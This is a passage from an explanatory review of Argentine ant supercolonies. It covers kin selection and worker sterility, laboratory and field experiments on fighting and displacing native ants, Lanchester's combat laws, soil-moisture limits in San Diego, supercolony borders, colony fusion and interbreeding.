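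The explanation is also much weaker overseas. In a supercolony hundreds of kilometres long, most ants live far from any rival, and a selfish mutant in the interior could spread for a long time before it affected competition with rivals at the border.

### What can a sterile worker gain by cheating?

Argentine ant workers are sterile, which limits how help can break down. A worker that stops feeding larvae saves effort but cannot use it to produce offspring, so the cost term in Hamilton's rule is close to zero. At zero relatedness, selection would favour neither lazy nor hard-working workers, and their behaviour could change only through mutation and chance.

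The sterility of Argentine ant workers also has a disadvantage, because it prevents selection from acting directly on their genes. According to AntWiki, the dead-end argument may not apply to some wood ants of the genus *Formica*, whose workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Selection can therefore act directly on the genes of those workers.

Worker sterility also doesn't prevent larvae from cheating. A female larva gives up all its potential offspring by becoming a worker, so if workers help unrelated ants, selection should favour females that develop into queens. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* makes this prediction for wood ants.

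However, a larva's development into a queen depends partly on the workers, which feed it and may attack it if it starts to become one. A larva with a selfish mutation would therefore have to develop into a queen despite the workers. It is not known whether their attacks are enough to stop such mutations.

### How long would a breakdown take?

Vogel and colleagues reject selfish mutants as the reason supercolonies at Otamendi disappear so quickly, because they expect such changes to take much longer. This seems right for the decay of worker behaviour. Suppose that in each generation, mutations disable one in every 100,000 copies of a gene that only workers use. Argentine ant queens typically live for about a year, so a century is roughly 100 generations. By then, about 0.1% of the copies would be faulty, and it would take around 69,000 years for half of them to fail. Many genes that workers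 need are probably also useful to queens, which would slow the decay further.

A selfish mutation could spread much faster once it had appeared. If it doubled a female larva's chance of becoming a queen, and the ants in a supercolony mixed completely, its frequency would grow by about 62% a generation while it was rare. The growth would be faster if males did not carry the mutation without benefiting from it. Even so, it would rise from one in a million to one in ten in about 24 years.

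How far such a mutation spreads therefore depends on the supercolony's age. At the rate of loss seen at Otamendi, a supercolony lasts about three years on average. In that time the mutation would become only four times as common, although founders could carry it into a new supercolony. The large overseas supercolonies have existed for about a century, which is long enough for the mutation to take over if the ants mix well.

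In reality they mix poorly, because queens walk only short distances. The mutation would spread outwards from one place, and nests there would begin to run short of workers. Neighbouring nests without the mutation might then take over the ground. This competition within the supercolony could contain the mutation even where there were no rivals nearby.

The survival of the overseas supercolonies so far is therefore weak evidence about their future. They may be at the start of a slow decay, or local competition or attacks by workers may be preventing selfish mutants from spreading. The necessary selfish mutation may also never have occurred.

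### Local families and newer tests

*Unicolonial ants* considers two ways kin selection might continue inside a supercolony. Relatives may stay close together because ants don't move far, which biologists call population viscosity. Workers may also recognise and favour their closest relatives, which is called nepotism.

There is some evidence for viscosity in wood ants. Helanterä (2009), in *Do unicolonial wood ants favor kin?*, discusses a supercolony that turned out to contain several extended families, which lived together peacefully even though the ants seemed to recognise members of other families as non-kin. Hakala and colleagues (2020), in *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant*, also found limited gene flow within a *Formica* supercolony. Some of its nests were aggressive to each other, so it was less united than the word supercolony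 suggests.

Living near relatives does not automatically favour help, because nearby relatives also compete for the same food and nest sites. Helping one relative may then harm another.

Neither possibility has much support in the Argentine ant. At Otamendi, the genetic differences between nests of one supercolony were detectable but tiny. In an experiment in Europe, workers inspected ants from distant nests no more often than their own nestmates, so there was no sign that they can recognize closer relatives. The experiment did not test whether workers favor some larvae over others within a nest.

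*Supergenes as drivers of ant evolution* (Chapuisat, 2023) reviews five separate ant lineages in which a supergene, a large group of genes inherited together, determines whether colonies have one queen or many. Some variants linked to many queens are passed on to more offspring than normal inheritance would predict, so they can spread even if they don't make the colony more successful. The Argentine ant is not among the five lineages, so this does not explain its supercolonies, but it shows that many-queen societies can persist partly for reasons other than the benefits of cooperation.

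The dead-end prediction still lacks a decisive test. Helanterä called the persistence of supercolonies "enigmatic" in his 2022 review. In his interview with Gibson and Krapf, he said biologists need to follow supercolonies from their beginnings to their decline, and he hoped for statistical comparisons across the ant family tree. These could test whether unicolonial lineages die out more often than others or more often return to ordinary colonies. Biologists could also check whether harmful mutations build up faster in genes that only workers use, a sign of decay that would appear long before a supercolony collapsed.

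## Does peace between nests explain how Argentine ants displace other species?

Peace between nests probably helps Argentine ants displace other species, but it isn't enough on its own. In experiments, colonies that do not fight each other lose fewer workers, collect more food and grow larger, and larger colonies are better at defending food from other ants. But even without fighting between nests, Argentine ants fail to spread into dry ground and do not easily displace another invasive ant that also forms supercolonies.

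According to the proposed explanation, colonies that defend territories against their own species lose workers in fights, and workers on guard cannot collect food. A supercolony has these losses only at its borders, so the same land can support more workers. More workers find more food and win more fights over it with native ants, which then go short of food, lose workers and disappear. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

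### What fighting costs a colony

Holway, Suarez and Case measured how much fighting between nests harms Argentine ants in *Loss of Intraspecific Aggression in the Success of a Widespread Invasive Social Insect* (1998). They collected ants at six sites in southern California, two each in Encinitas, La Jolla and Temecula. From these they made 44 laboratory colonies, each with 500 workers, three queens and some brood. Plastic tubes connected each pair of colonies to a shared arena that contained all their food.

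The researchers compared three kinds of pairs:

| Kind of pair | Pairs in the analysis | Average distance between the source nests |
|---|---|---|
| From different sites, fighting | 6 | 45 km |
| From different sites, peaceful | 9 | 44 km |
| From the same site, peaceful | 6 | 20 m |

Every ten days, the researchers removed and counted the dead workers. They also counted the workers in the arena and put out 15 dead fruit flies to see how many the ants carried off in 15 minutes. They did this for seven periods, long enough for eggs laid at the start to develop into workers.

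A larger share of workers died in the fighting pairs. Deaths fell after the first period, when the two colonies settled on a border and workers began to guard the tubes that led back to their nests. But the fighting colonies still sent out a smaller share of their workers and collected flies more slowly. By the end, the peaceful pairs had more than three times as much brood and about twice as many workers.

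Pairs of colonies from different sites grew as well as pairs from the same site, provided they did not fight. In 10 of the 15 peaceful pairs, the queens of both colonies moved into the same nest. Whole colonies from places up to 80 kilometres apart lived together and raised brood, which is stronger evidence of cooperation than a short test with two ants in a dish.

The researchers could not randomly choose which colonies in the experiment would fight, because that depended on where the ants came from. Five of the six fighting pairs included ants from the same site in Temecula, which fought the ants from every other site. If the Temecula ants bred poorly for some other reason, the results would exaggerate the harm done by fighting. The deaths and the guards at the tubes make fighting the more likely cause, but the six pairs provide less independent evidence than six pairs with no site in common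 would.

The remaining fighting pair, from one site in Encinitas and one in La Jolla, is harder to explain. Ants from these two sites fought each other but lived peacefully with ants from the same three other sites. This should not happen if a colony consists of all the ants that accept one another, and Holway, Suarez and Case do not explain it.

Fighting probably also harmed colonies more in the shared arena than it does outdoors. Every worker that went out for food in the arena could meet an enemy, while in a large territory most workers forage far from the border. Fighting should therefore harm small colonies, such as those at Otamendi in Argentina, more than it harms a supercolony hundreds of kilometres long.

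The paper's title refers to a loss of aggression after introduction, but the later discovery of supercolonies in South America has cast doubt on that loss. The laboratory results still apply because they concern the harm fighting does, not why some ants don't fight.

### From more workers to more food

That experiment included no other ant species, so it could not show whether larger colonies harm their rivals. To harm rivals, the extra workers must either reach food before other ants or drive them away from it. According to *An experimental study of competition between fire ants and Argentine ants*, field studies by Human and Gordon in 1996 and by Holway in 1999 found that introduced Argentine ants discovered food faster than native ants and were better at taking it from competitors.

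Argentine ants' success does not come from the strength of individual workers. In California, their workers are smaller than those of many native ants they displace. In *Effects of colony-level variation on competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant* (2001), Holway and Case tested them against *Forelius mccooki*, a native ant that defends itself with chemicals. The Argentine ants started most of the fights between single workers but often retreated or were injured, partly because starting a fight exposed them to the other ant's chemicals.

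Colony size mattered when groups competed. In two experiments, Argentine ants kept an average of more than ten workers at a bait in the presence of *Forelius* only if their colony had more than 1,000 workers and lived in a single nest. The single-nest condition suggests that having several nests is no advantage in itself, and that the same number of workers may be less effective when spread out. Peace between nests helps in a contest only if it allows more workers to gather in the same place.

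Holway and Suarez tested the link between peace and displacement more directly in *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant* (2004). They reared *Forelius* colonies alongside pairs of Argentine ant colonies that either fought each other or lived peacefully. The *Forelius* colonies living with peaceful pairs laid fewer eggs, foraged less actively and had fewer living workers than those living with fighting pairs.

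They then introduced laboratory colonies of Argentine ants in places where wild colonies of the two species competed. When the introduced colonies fought the resident Argentine ants, the Argentine ants abandoned baits if *Forelius* was present, but when they did not fight, the Argentine ants kept the baits.

This is the closest test of the explanation as a whole, because it connects fighting among Argentine ants to the success of another species. Adding peaceful colonies provided a comparison, so the disturbance of adding new ants cannot account for the result. However, the peaceful newcomers may have added workers to the Argentine side while the hostile ones drew workers away from it, so the difference between the two treatments could exaggerate the effect of fighting alone. A sudden attack by newcomers may also be more disruptive than an old border, since deaths in the earlier experiment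 fell once the colonies had settled their border. Losing a bait is also a much smaller setback than disappearing from an area.

Holway and Suarez also looked for the same effect in South America, at a site along the Río de la Plata in Argentina. In two different years, they found fewer ant species where Argentine ants were denser. They attribute the differences in density to local differences in colony structure, but the presence of many other ant species could also keep Argentine ants scarce.

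### Lanchester's laws

Equations from military theory can be used to calculate how much numbers matter in a fight. The English engineer Frederick William Lanchester developed them in the early 1900s to describe how two armies wear each other down, depending on their size and the strength of each soldier. The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied them to ants in 1993.

*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes two extreme kinds of battle. In one, the animals fight separate duels, and spare members of the larger group wait for a free opponent. In the other, members of the larger group attack isolated opponents together. Numbers matter much more in the second kind.

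Suppose that W weak fighters meet S strong ones. Each weak fighter kills at a rate w and each strong fighter at a rate s. On open ground, where everyone can reach an enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are attacking it:

dW/dt = −sS and dS/dt = −wW

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that wW² − sS² stays constant during the battle. The side with the larger product of kill rate and the square of its numbers wins, so this is called the square law.

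Take 1,000 weak fighters and 200 strong ones that kill ten times as fast. With w = 1 and s = 10, the constant quantity is

1 × 1,000² − 10 × 200² = 600,000

When the last strong fighter dies, S is zero and W² is 600,000, so about 775 weak fighters survive.

In single combats, the extra weak fighters have to wait their turn. Ten of them die for every strong fighter they kill, however many stand behind them. All 1,000 weak fighters die after killing 100 of the strong, and the other 100 strong fighters survive. Under this linear law, the constant quantity is wW − sS, so numbers are no longer squared:

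| | Open ground (square law) | Single combats (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the weak side | 1 × 1,000² = 1,000,000 | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 |
| Strength of the strong side | 10 × 200² = 400,000 | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Survivors | About 775 weak fighters | 100 strong fighters |
| Weak fighters needed for an even fight | About 632 | 2,000 |

In Holway, Suarez and Case's experiment, peaceful colonies ended up with about twice as many workers. If all those workers could join a fight on open ground, doubling their number would help as much as quadrupling each worker's kill rate. If they fought one-on-one, it would help only as much as doubling that rate.

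But the workers have to arrive together. Suppose the 1,000 weak fighters, who would have won together, come to the open battlefield in ten groups of 100, each arriving after the previous one has died. Each group reduces S² by 100² / 10, or 1,000. After all ten groups have died, S² has fallen from 40,000 to 30,000, so about 173 strong fighters are still alive.

A supercolony's total population is therefore a poor measure of its fighting strength. Its strength at a bait depends on how many workers can reach it in time, and at Jasper Ridge those workers came from nearby nests. Peace over hundreds of kilometres can still help in many places at once, because the nests in each place have no neighbouring enemies of their own species.

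### Argentine ants against meat ants

The two laws predict that broken ground should favour strong fighters, because it prevents a large group from surrounding a small one. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested this prediction in a video game and with live ants.

The game was *Age of Empires II*, in which players can design a battlefield and choose different types of soldier. *Ant warfare*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports that a small army of strong knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on featureless ground. Where barriers of water divided the ground, nine knights could defeat up to 70. The results followed Lanchester's laws even though the game's designers had not programmed them into it.

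For the live battles, the researchers used the meat ant (*Iridomyrmex purpureus*), a large Australian species whose workers are about 8 millimetres long. They put 20 meat ants in with 5 to 200 Argentine ants. Some battles took place in plain plastic containers and others in the same containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as the theory predicted.

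However, ZME Science and Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles* both report that the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every group battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. The experiment shows that more meat ants die when they face more Argentine ants or fight on open ground, but it doesn't show Argentine ants defeating a strong species.

Lanchester's laws suggest why 200 Argentine ants may have been too few. Under the square law, 20 fighters can beat 200 only if each kills more than 100 times as fast as each enemy does, because (200 / 20)² is 100. Under the linear law, each has to kill only more than ten times as fast. According to ZME Science, a meat ant has nearly 40 times the mass of an Argentine ant, so it could plausibly kill much faster.

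If meat ants killed 150 times as fast as Argentine ants, for example, 20 of them would lose on open ground to 245 or more Argentine ants, only slightly more than the experiment used. In one-on-one fights, the same 20 could beat almost 3,000. A wild Argentine ant colony might be able to send several hundred workers to one place, so terrain could decide the outcome. But nobody knows the real ratio of kill rates, and real fights probably fall somewhere between the two laws.

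The ants in the containers also had no nest to defend and no way to leave, whereas ants at a bait in the wild can retreat. ZME Science reports that single meat ants usually ignored single Argentine ants, and that groups of Argentine ants did not want to fight a single meat ant. Species that often avoid fighting may displace each other mostly by taking food, which these experiments did not measure.

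Lymbery and colleagues connect their results to the common observation that invasive ants do especially well on disturbed land. Clearing undergrowth and fallen wood leaves the ground more open, so large numbers of small ants can fight more effectively. The researchers suggest that putting natural debris back might help larger native ants, and others could test this. But disturbance can also remove native ants directly or change the supply of food and water, so the success of Argentine ants on disturbed land is only weak evidence that they win there because they can surround their enemies.

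### What happens to native ants

Argentine ants reduce populations of native ants and other arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) wherever they become established, according to Heller. They also disrupt mutualisms, in which two species benefit each other. For instance, some plants rely on native ants to disperse their seeds.

The best evidence that Argentine ants cause these losses comes from repeated surveys of the same sites as an invasion advances. These surveys can show whether native ants disappear when Argentine ants arrive, whereas a single comparison of invaded and uninvaded sites can't rule out that native ants were already scarce in the invaded ones. *Historical resurveys provide support for abiotic limits to Argentine ant invasion* (Hathaway, Menke and Holway, 2025) cites several studies from California that followed sites for several years and recorded native ants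 disappearing as Argentine ants moved into suitable natural areas.

Hathaway and colleagues themselves surveyed two protected areas on the coast of San Diego County, where other researchers had looked for Argentine ants in the 1990s. They found far fewer native ant species where the Argentine ants had stayed:

| Argentine ants at the sampling points | Native species per point, Torrey Pines | Native species per point, Point Loma |
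|---|---|---|
| Present in both surveys | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| Absent in both surveys | 3.58 | 3.55 |
| Present in the 1990s, absent in the resurvey | 3.63 | No such points |

The last row shows that points where Argentine ants had disappeared had as many native species as points where neither survey had found Argentine ants. This suggests that native ants can return once the invaders leave. It also makes it less likely that Argentine ants had simply occupied places where few native ants could live.

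But the table gives the number of native species only for the resurvey, so it doesn't show how many lived at each point in the 1990s. Some native species may have survived beside the Argentine ants at the points the invaders later left. Those points also tended to have drier soil than the points the invaders kept, and dry soil may suit some native ants better.

None of these surveys can show why Argentine ants displaced native ants. The natives would also decline if the invaders were numerous because of plentiful food or a lack of parasites.

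### Other advantages overseas

Holway, Suarez and Case suggest that Argentine ants benefit from having left their natural enemies behind. In South America, these may include phorid flies, whose larvae develop inside ants. Such flies can make an otherwise dominant ant species less able to compete with its neighbours. The researchers think that escape from enemies and peace between nests probably work together.

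All the ants in the laboratory comparison came from California, so the fighting and peaceful colonies had equally escaped their South American enemies. A lack of enemies therefore can't explain why the peaceful colonies grew faster, but it could still explain much of the species' success overseas. To separate its effect from that of peace between nests in the wild, researchers would need to compare colonies with and without those enemies.

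*An experimental study of competition between fire ants and Argentine ants* reports that in South America, Argentine ants and red imported fire ants live among many other ant species, and often near each other. One hypothesis is that intense competition there made both species strong competitors before people moved them. This would also help explain why they can displace native ants in places where competition was weaker.

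Food may give Argentine ants another advantage. They collect honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids, scale insects and related insects excrete as they feed on plants. A steady supply of sugar can sustain a large workforce, which might then defend the honeydew producers against other ants. Gardens and orchards may suit Argentine ants especially well because they contain many of these producers.

All colonies in the 1998 laboratory experiment received the same food, including sugar water, so differences in diet do not explain why the peaceful colonies grew faster. The sugar water may still have helped them grow as large as they did. Peace saves workers, but a colony needs enough food to raise more. The experiments described here do not show how much peace would benefit colonies where honeydew is scarce.

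Water is even more important in dry regions. Menke and Holway (2006) used drip irrigation to moisten dry ground next to areas where Argentine ants already lived. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the ants spread into it and retreated to a similar extent after the irrigation stopped. Because the experiment changed the soil without changing which ants accepted one another, it is good evidence that water can determine whether Argentine ants occupy a place, even if peace between nests affects how many can live there.

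### Dry soil in San Diego County

The 2025 resurvey shows how long such limits can last. The original researchers surveyed 95 points at Torrey Pines State Reserve and 16 at the Point Loma Ecological Conservation Area between 1995 and 1997. Hathaway and colleagues resurveyed all 111 points between 2022 and 2024, long enough afterward for the ants to have spread through both areas by budding.

At Torrey Pines, the number of points with Argentine ants fell from 71 to 44, and the ants did not occupy any new points. At Point Loma, the number rose only from four to five.

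Differences in method might have made the decline look larger than it was. In the original survey, the researchers left five glass jars in the ground at each point for five days to trap ants. For the resurvey at Torrey Pines, the researchers used three smaller tubes for two days. They therefore returned at least twice to points where Argentine ants seemed to have disappeared. They searched for up to an hour and, if they found none, put out cookie crumbs as bait. Across both sites, they found Argentine ants at only three points where the traps had missed them, so weaker trapping is unlikely to explain most of the 27 losses.

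The pattern of losses also fits the idea that moisture limits where Argentine ants can live. At Torrey Pines, Argentine ants had occupied every point on the two common soils that hold water best. On one of the two driest soils, more than half the points had no Argentine ants even in the 1990s. The ants later disappeared from more points than expected on the two driest soils and from fewer than expected on the other two. At Point Loma, all the invaded points lay close to irrigated land or downhill from it.

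Hathaway and colleagues did not change the soil themselves, so they cannot rule out other causes. Moisture might affect the ants indirectly, for instance by changing the plants. But competition from native ants seems unlikely to explain the limit. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed native ants from ground unsuitable for Argentine ants, and the Argentine ants still did not move in.

The retreat at Torrey Pines was also local. Some introduced populations elsewhere have collapsed, but recent surveys across the San Diego region found no general decline. The ants remained abundant beside a creek in the same reserve. Less irrigation over the past two decades may have contributed to their losses on drier ground nearby.

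### The big-headed ant

Even where there is enough water, Argentine ants may meet rivals they cannot easily displace. One is the big-headed ant (*Pheidole megacephala*), an invasive species found in tropical and subtropical regions worldwide. It also forms supercolonies, so peace between nests does not give Argentine ants a unique advantage over it.

*Invasion of the big-headed ant (Pheidole megacephala) in southern California* (Frazer and Holway, 2025) maps two urban populations of big-headed ants. Argentine ants surrounded most of each population. In 2024, one population occupied 14 hectares in Costa Mesa, where officials had first reported it ten years earlier. The other, in San Diego, occupied 114 hectares and had grown by 12 hectares in a year. Inside these areas, the only other ant the researchers commonly saw was *Brachymyrmex patagonicus*.

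The big-headed ants in San Diego had not clearly taken land from the Argentine ants. They expanded only into areas where the researchers had found no Argentine ants the year before, and their border bent inward in some places where Argentine ants were common. Studies elsewhere, including in Hawaii and Bermuda, have also found that the two species tend to occupy separate areas. A well-established population of either species may therefore be able to keep the other out.

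Frazer and Holway looked for differences that might give big-headed ants or Argentine ants an advantage over the other. They collected both species at ten locations around the San Diego population and kept groups of ten workers in tubes at different humidities. In the driest tubes, half the workers died within an average of 3.9 hours for big-headed ants and 4.8 hours for Argentine ants. At moderate humidity, the averages were 10.8 and 11.8 hours. Neither species was significantly better at resisting dry air.

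The researchers also compared nitrogen isotopes (forms of nitrogen with different masses) in ants from 18 pairs of locations. The isotope ratio reflects how much of an animal's food comes from other animals. The average values, 9.5 for the big-headed ants and 9.8 for the Argentine ants, again did not differ significantly. Similar diets make competition more likely, but different foods can also produce similar isotope values.

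These results do not show which species will prevail. Big-headed ants might dig deeper nests and survive in drier places, although Frazer and Holway did not measure this. On Bermuda, big-headed ants live in warmer and sunnier places than Argentine ants do. If the San Diego population of big-headed ants spread by budding at about 33 metres a year, it would be about 18 years old. It has therefore probably held territory among Argentine ants for much longer than the one year for which researchers have mapped its border.

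## What happens where two supercolonies meet?

Where two Argentine ant supercolonies meet, their workers fight along a narrow border week after week, and the two sides almost never interbreed. Most evidence suggests that contact makes the ants more hostile, but small laboratory colonies have sometimes merged, mainly when their ants were not very aggressive to begin with.

Biologists discovered these borders fairly recently. According to *Supercolonies* (2010), a post on Moffett's blog, until researchers found that California had several supercolonies, people thought the state's Argentine ants never fought each other. The mistake was easy to make because an observer inside a supercolony sees no fighting, and most of its ants live far from any border.

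### The borders near San Diego

*Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) reports that biologists knew of five supercolonies in southern California by 2006, and that the largest bordered three of the others. In *When supercolonies collide*, Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and colleagues (2006) examined 16 places where supercolonies touched, involving three pairs, and found an abrupt, well-defined border at each. They returned to nine of these places every week for six months and saw consistent, intense fighting. The number of deaths varied but was often large.

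Moffett describes these borders as centimetres wide and kilometres long. An ant that strays just past the border is likely to die. The borders don't follow changes in the environment, and van Wilgenburg and colleagues say in their diet study that ants on both sides have the same surroundings and local food. Differences in habitat or diet are therefore unlikely to cause the fighting. Distance didn't explain it either, since nests farther apart were no more hostile to each other than nests close together.

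Melissa Thomas estimated the deaths by collecting dead workers every week along short sections of the borders. According to Seethaler, she calculated that fighting around the Lake Hodges supercolony killed at least 15 million workers in six months. This total is an extrapolation, so it depends on whether the sampled sections were typical. Whitfield's *Ant geopolitics* gives the territory's perimeter as 30 kilometres. If the ants fought along all of it, 15 million deaths would be about three per metre of border each day, or 500 per metre over the six months. If they fought along only part of it, the rate there would be higher.

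The fighting barely moved the borders. Whitfield writes that each side gained ground at times between April and September 2004, but that over longer periods there was a stalemate. A dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, *Evolution of Invasive Ant Supercolonies Across a Dynamic Social Landscape*, describes a border that has existed for more than twenty years. But not every border is this stable, as the Lake Hodges supercolony has since expanded elsewhere in California.

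### How a supercolony can afford constant war

As a supercolony's territory grows, its area increases faster than the length of its border, so it has more workers per metre of border to replace those that die. A large supercolony can therefore lose millions of workers without becoming much weaker. *Supercolonies* uses this to explain how Argentine ants can keep fighting without pause.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that two supercolonies have circular territories with ten ants per square metre, and that fighting along their borders kills ants at the Lake Hodges rate. One is 145 metres across, the average length at Otamendi in Argentina, and the other has a border of 30 kilometres:

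| | Small supercolony | Large supercolony |
|---|---|---|
| Length of border | 456 m | 30 km |
| Area | 1.65 hectares | 72 km² |
| Ants | 165,000 | 716 million |
| Deaths at the border each month | 38,000 | 2.5 million |
| Deaths as a share of all ants | 23% | 0.35% |

Argentine ant workers live for less than five months on average, so about a fifth of them die each month anyway. Border fighting would roughly double the death rate in the small supercolony but make almost no difference in the large one. The example probably exaggerates the losses of small supercolonies, because those at Otamendi often had empty ground between them. It also counts the dead of both sides against one supercolony. However, it assumes a circular territory, and a real one with the same length of border would hold fewer ants, so a larger share of them would die. Even with a tenth of the ants, though, the large supercolony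 would lose only 3.5% a month.

Moffett doubts that bringing in rival colonies would work as pest control against a well-established supercolony of Argentine ants. He suggests that fighting between colonies should reduce the ants' density, but the newcomers would be few and surrounded by enemies, while the residents would lose only a tiny share of their workers.

### Does contact calm the ants or make them more hostile?

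Many territorial animals are less aggressive towards their neighbours than towards strangers, which biologists call the dear enemy or dear neighbour effect. Neighbours that have settled on a border can both save energy by not fighting. In the nasty neighbour effect, animals treat neighbours worse than strangers. Czaczkes (2023), in *Not dear neighbours*, notes that which effect occurs depends on the animals' ecology and environment.

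Argentine ants seem to be more aggressive towards rivals from nearby nests than towards rivals from distant ones. Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and Suarez (2007), in *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants*, compared workers from nests beside a border with workers from nests too far away for the two sides to meet. Workers from different supercolonies always fought, but those from nests beside the border were consistently more aggressive. Differences in relatedness or genetic similarity could not explain this.

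Nests beside a border might differ from other nests for reasons unrelated to past fights, so the researchers ran a laboratory experiment in which they controlled the amount of contact between colonies that had never met. Aggression rose after the colonies could interact and fell again after the researchers cut the connections between them. The mere presence of an aggressive supercolony was enough to raise aggression.

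This is better evidence that contact causes the extra hostility than the field comparison is, because the researchers changed the contact themselves. The later fall in aggression suggests that the effect wears off unless the ants keep meeting enemies, as they constantly do at a border in the wild.

Contact can also change which side attacks. In *Intraspecific competition influences the symmetry and intensity of aggression in the Argentine ant* (Thomas, Tsutsui and Holway, 2005), one laboratory colony often attacked another that responded peacefully. In all five such cases, the aggression became mutual after contact with a hostile colony. This weakens the idea that genetically uniform colonies displace diverse ones by attacking ants that don't fight back, because the advantage may disappear soon after the colonies meet.

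Rowles and Silverman (2007) reported the opposite result at a conference, in *Sustained contact reduces aggression between adjacent Argentine ant supercolonies*. They collected ants at a border, 100 metres away from it, and from a third supercolony that was not a neighbour, then connected pairs of colonies in the laboratory. All combinations were highly aggressive before contact, but after two days of it they had almost stopped fighting.

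Even then, the colonies did not merge. No queens moved across, and further aggression tests showed that the colonies were still separate. Rowles and Silverman acknowledge that their result contradicts similar studies and the situation in the field, where the border persisted.

One possible explanation is that the laboratory colonies were closed, so the same survivors met repeatedly and may have become used to each other or learned to keep apart. At a wild border, new workers constantly replace the dead and meet unfamiliar enemies. The 1998 experiment by Holway, Suarez and Case fits this explanation, because deaths in the hostile pairs fell after workers began guarding the tubes between the colonies. But no experiment has tested whether a supply of new workers keeps the fighting going, and Rowles and Silverman themselves planned further tests under more natural conditions.

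### When colonies merge

Argentine ants from different colonies sometimes merge into a single colony, at least in the laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from ants from the southeastern United States, which has many small colonies that are usually hostile to each other.

Vasquez and Silverman (2004), in *Can fusion of Argentine ant colonies explain supercolony formation?*, put together pairs of colonies with different levels of aggression. All the low-aggression pairs merged within four hours. Pairs with intermediate aggression lost some workers and only a few merged, while the highly aggressive pairs lost many workers and never merged. After six months, the merged colonies were much larger than those that stayed separate.

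In another conference summary, Vasquez and Silverman describe fusion as somewhat easier. Moderately aggressive pairs merged readily, and even a few highly aggressive pairs merged. In both summaries, fusion is most likely when the ants fight little at first, but the summaries differ on how much fighting prevents it.

Odour helps explain which colonies merge. Vásquez, Schal and Silverman (2009), in *Colony fusion in Argentine ants is guided by worker and queen cuticular hydrocarbon profile similarity*, paired six southeastern colonies for six months. Colonies with more similar cuticular hydrocarbons merged more often and tended to be more alike genetically. After a merger, the workers' hydrocarbon mixture was intermediate between those of the two original colonies, and the queens' odour seemed to blend too. Workers in colonies that did not merge kept their own odour.

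The ants may therefore have mixed their odours by grooming and feeding each other, as members of a colony ordinarily do. They would have to tolerate each other long enough for the mixing to begin. If this is what happened, contact could make two similar colonies more alike, while two very different ones would keep killing each other before their odours could blend.

Merging did not seem to harm the colonies. Vásquez, Vargo and Silverman (2012), in *Fusion between Southeastern United States Argentine Ant Colonies*, found that after six months, merged colonies had produced 47% more workers and had twice as many queens as pairs that stayed separate. Production per queen and per worker was about the same, so the gain came from having more ants. All the queens in the merged colonies produced worker offspring.

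The researchers suggest that such a mixture of offspring could make a colony less aggressive towards others and so lead to further mergers. This might help newly arrived colonies grow in places where people have introduced the ants several times. The hypothesis is reasonable for small, young colonies, but merging doesn't seem to have united the ants of the Southeast. The species had been there for more than a century when Buczkowski and colleagues tested ants from different sites, and they still usually fought, although many of those colonies lived too far apart to have had a chance to merge.

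Fusion is a poor explanation for the huge supercolonies of California. They are highly aggressive toward each other where they meet, and colonies that were highly aggressive toward each other rarely or never merged in the laboratory. Thomas and colleagues also took the persistent borders near San Diego as evidence against the idea that easier living conditions overseas had led colonies to fuse.

### Do ants mate across the border?

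Ants of different supercolonies rarely seem to interbreed, even when they live side by side. Thomas and colleagues examined microsatellites along six lines that crossed supercolony borders in California. Average genetic differentiation (F<sub>ST</sub>) was 0.08 between nests of the same supercolony and 0.29 between nests of different ones. The contrast was especially strong at the borders, where interbreeding should have reduced it first.

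Even a little interbreeding would have measurably reduced the genetic difference between the supercolonies. Suppose two populations of equal size are in contact, and 1% of the breeding ants on each side come from the other side in every generation. The difference in the frequency of each allele then shrinks by 2% a generation, and F<sub>ST</sub>, which depends on the square of that difference, shrinks by about 4%. After 20 generations, or roughly 20 years, F<sub>ST</sub> would have fallen by more than half. If only one breeding ant in a thousand came from the other side, it would have fallen by about 8%, which would be hard to detect. The genetic results therefore make regular interbreeding very unlikely, but they can't rule out an occasional mating.

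The study also found that aggression increased with genetic differentiation. Seethaler quotes Thomas as saying this is strong evidence that a lack of genetic diversity allows supercolonies to form. But this correlation would appear even if the ants responded only to a shared label from South America, because ants from the same supercolony are peaceful toward each other and genetically alike.

In Europe, Jaquiery et al. likewise found no ants of mixed ancestry where the main and Catalonian supercolonies meet. Less is known about mating between supercolonies in Japan, where tests by Hayasaka and colleagues measured aggression but not interbreeding. In these tests between groups of five ants, ants from the inland city of Nara were extremely hostile to three other supercolonies, with average aggression scores of 3.90 to 3.95, compared with 0 among themselves.

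Mating across a border is difficult for Argentine ants because young queens mate inside the nest where they grew up, and a foreign male would have to get in alive. Eyer and colleagues note that workers attack males and queens from other supercolonies, not just workers. In most other ants, winged males and females mate away from their nests, so genes pass even between hostile colonies. Hostility and mating inside the nest together keep Argentine ant supercolonies genetically separate.

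Ants near a supercolony's border can also become genetically different from ants farther inside it. The Berkeley dissertation compared candidate recognition genes in these two groups. It found no significant difference in the strength of natural selection, but the groups differed genetically, mostly at the border that had existed for more than twenty years. In the Large Supercolony, these differences were mainly in candidate recognition genes. Living beside an enemy may have influenced the differences, or they may have developed because ants moved little between the border and nests a few hundred metres away.

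### Are supercolonies separate species?

Supercolonies don't seem to interbreed, so Moffett calls each of them "virtually a sibling species". Sibling species are separate species that look almost identical. Under a widely used definition, members of a species can breed with one another but not with members of other groups, and supercolonies come close to meeting that definition.

If the separation lasts, each supercolony will accumulate its own mutations. This could also happen in other ants that form supercolonies. *Societies Drifting Apart?* says that mating flights are rare or absent in such species and that mating often takes place inside the nest or supercolony.

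But the barrier between Argentine ant supercolonies consists largely of workers killing intruders. None of these studies shows that a queen and a male from different supercolonies would have unhealthy or sterile offspring if the workers left them alone. The laboratory mergers show that hostile colonies sometimes end up raising brood together, which would give their young queens and males a chance to mate.

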